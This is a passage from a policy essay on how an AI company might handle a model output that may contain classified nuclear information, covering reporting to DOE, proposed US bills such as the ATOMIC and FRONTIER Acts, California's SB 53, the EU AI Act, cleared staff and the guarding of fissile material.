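The tester should stop asking questions, because more would make the answer more complete. The tester also shouldn't check the answer with another company's model, which would put it on that company's servers, or paste it into a group chat or an error report. The tester's company should take the answer out of shared logs and backups, keep one encrypted copy offline, and record who has seen it and which version of the model produced it. That record should leave out the prompt, because its choice of papers may be the most sensitive part.

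Deleting everything would be simpler, but the model could still give the same answer to someone else the next day, and the company would have nothing to show the government or to use in fixing the problem. Keeping one copy is probably legal, at least according to what Department of Energy (DOE) officials told Congress in 1980. A company with federal contracts should get legal advice sooner, because the law on disclosure is stricter for contractors. Even then, the lawyer can advise the company without reading the answer.

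It would be a mistake for the tester to ask someone they know at a weapons laboratory, even if that person could quickly settle the matter. The "no comment" rule forbids that person to confirm anything, and one more person would have seen the text.

The company therefore has to go to DOE. Part 1045 gives a postal address for sending questions to the director of the Office of Classification. It prohibits retribution against anyone who asks about DOE's classification policies, but doesn't clearly protect someone who admits to having a possible secret. The letter should say only that the company has computer-generated text that may need a classification review, and ask how to deliver it. The text, the prompt and the list of papers shouldn't go by ordinary mail or email. A company that already works with NNSA can ask its contact there to arrange a secure handover.

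After that, the rules give the company little help:

- It must protect the text as if it were secret, but it has no approved safe or computer.
- If it doesn't plan to publish the text, a derivative classifier is supposed to review it. The company doesn't employ one.
- DOE's deadlines for classification decisions apply when an agency's own official forwards a document, and a private company has no such official.

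The rules also don't mention the model, which could repeat the answer at any time. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can block answers on that narrow subject while it waits for a reply. If it was about to publish the weights, it should delay. But a reply may never come, and a small company would eventually have to decide without one.

### Clear thresholds and someone to call

Zhang and Henderson's proposal for federal thresholds, with an evaluation process open to small developers, would fix much of this. DOE could publish a telephone number, a secure way to deliver a document and a deadline for its reply. This would reveal nothing about weapons and probably wouldn't need a new law.

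If reporting were easy, DOE might receive too much harmless material, because the people reporting can't tell a textbook explanation from a secret. But DOE already tells reviewers at other agencies that there is no penalty for referring too much. DOE could also give small developers NNSA's risk indicators to use as a first check, and an expert could quickly dismiss most of the remaining reports.

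Thresholds are harder to write without revealing secrets, but DOE could base the threshold on an unclassified test. Developers whose models failed basic questions about nuclear engineering would need to do nothing more, and the others would have to contact DOE. Many developers of harmless models would have to contact DOE as a result, but small companies would at least know when they needed to.

### Mandatory testing

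Several bills in Congress would go further and require large developers to let the government examine their models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. DOE would offer classified testing, and developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a model, including by publishing open weights, without meeting these requirements would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

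The bill requires developers to take part in testing, but doesn't require their models to pass. A company whose model did very badly on a nuclear test could apparently still release it, unless another law prevented that.

The ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced in July 2026, is specifically about nuclear risks. It would have NNSA test advanced models for seven years, with help from the national laboratories, and send Congress a first report within a year. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the bill would apply only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. Deseret News (2026) reports that using a very large amount of computing power could also bring a company under the law.

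The ATOMIC Act's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes "the generation of restricted data". Someone would have to decide whether an answer is RD before anyone could count it as an incident. This would be easier in a government test than in the example above. If NNSA's staff got the answer themselves on a government system, DOE could argue that the government had produced it, and the director of classification could make the decision without the Secretary.

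When Deseret News asked whether smaller companies might be the greater danger, Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, replied that many of them train their models on the answers of bigger models, so testing the big models would in effect test the small ones too. He gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. His argument is only partly right, because a model that learns from another may pick up some of its knowledge but won't necessarily refuse the same requests, and its developer can add new training data. An open-weight model from a company below the limit could be more dangerous than a more capable model with a filter.

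Testing would also take staff that NNSA, already short of people, may not have. If the tests were slow, companies would have to wait to release otherwise harmless models. Caprio responded to the worry about innovation by saying that the bill only gives the government an outside look at what models can do, and that limits on them are "a discussion" for later. That makes the ATOMIC Act easier to accept, but it also means the tests might change nothing.

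The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte, would put the Commerce Department in charge. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the largest would also need assessments by licensed private organizations. The risks include a model helping someone develop a nuclear weapon, if the help is "not publicly available" and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill excludes information available elsewhere in "a substantially similar form".

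This test is more practical than the definition of RD because an assessor without a clearance can search public sources. It would exclude an answer that only repeats an encyclopedia, and would probably cover a new combination of public facts. But the assessor still couldn't tell whether the combination was correct.

| Measure | What it would do about nuclear risk | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
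| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | DOE testing before release | Not passed |
| ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) | NNSA testing for nuclear risks | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Published plans and outside assessments | Not passed |
| California's SB 53 | Published plans and incident reports | Took effect in January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments for the most capable models | Fines possible from August 2026 |

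By mid-September, 11 AI bills had left committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). President Trump still opposes regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire. In the next Congress, a bill would still have to survive a veto, as Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. The three bills are therefore unlikely to become law soon in their present form.

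Other proposals would let officials block a model or shut it down. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft that would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Neither power would help much once people had downloaded a model's weights.

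### California and the European Union

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing its predecessor, SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with making a nuclear weapon, and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. Like the FRONTIER Act, it excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form. It doesn't list nuclear facts that models mustn't reveal, so federal law is less likely to override it.

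The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help them comply, and the code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among those risks. The rules took effect that August and apply to American companies that offer such models in Europe. The Commission's power to fine companies began in August 2026.

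Under either law, a useful report on a nuclear incident might describe what the model revealed, which could include RD. A state emergency office has no general authority to receive RD, and sending it to officials in Brussels would be worse. A company should report that something happened and leave out the technical details until DOE has reviewed them, although neither regulator could then judge how serious the incident was.

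### Cleared employees

If an AI company had its own cleared experts, they could read NNSA's findings and check whether a new filter blocked the right answers. They could also send material to DOE over secure channels. In 2026, the government was considering something similar for people in the industry who work on sensitive cryptography.

But those experts couldn't explain what they knew to the engineers who build the models, so the engineers would have to fix the problem without being told what it was. Even saying "that answer is wrong" could break the "no comment" rule.

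This difficulty is manageable because NNSA already solved a version of it by writing risk indicators that uncleared engineers could read. Cleared employees could propose updates to those indicators and ask DOE to review the updates before passing them on. These employees would be most useful when a company released a new model every few months and NNSA couldn't keep up. The arrangement would suit a company with government contracts and dozens of safety staff, but it wouldn't help the small developer in the example, whose staff couldn't get clearances.

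### Guarding the materials

Given Zhang and Henderson's doubts about restricting information, a government could accept that models will eventually explain a great deal about weapons, and concentrate on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, since nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one or the other. Guards, inspections and export licenses work no matter where a bomb maker got the instructions, even if they came from another country's open-weight model. They also don't require officials to judge millions of conversations.

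But information also helps people produce the material. A country with uranium and a cheaper way to enrich it might not need to steal anything, which is why DOE classified parts of the SILEX laser process. Secrecy about enrichment therefore helps keep the material hard to get, which this proposal depends on.

That objection is good for enrichment but much weaker for basic weapon design, given the result of the Nth Country Experiment. If DOE and the AI companies have to choose where to be strict, they should start with new methods of producing nuclear material. Spending more to guard existing stocks of that material would help whatever they decide about models.
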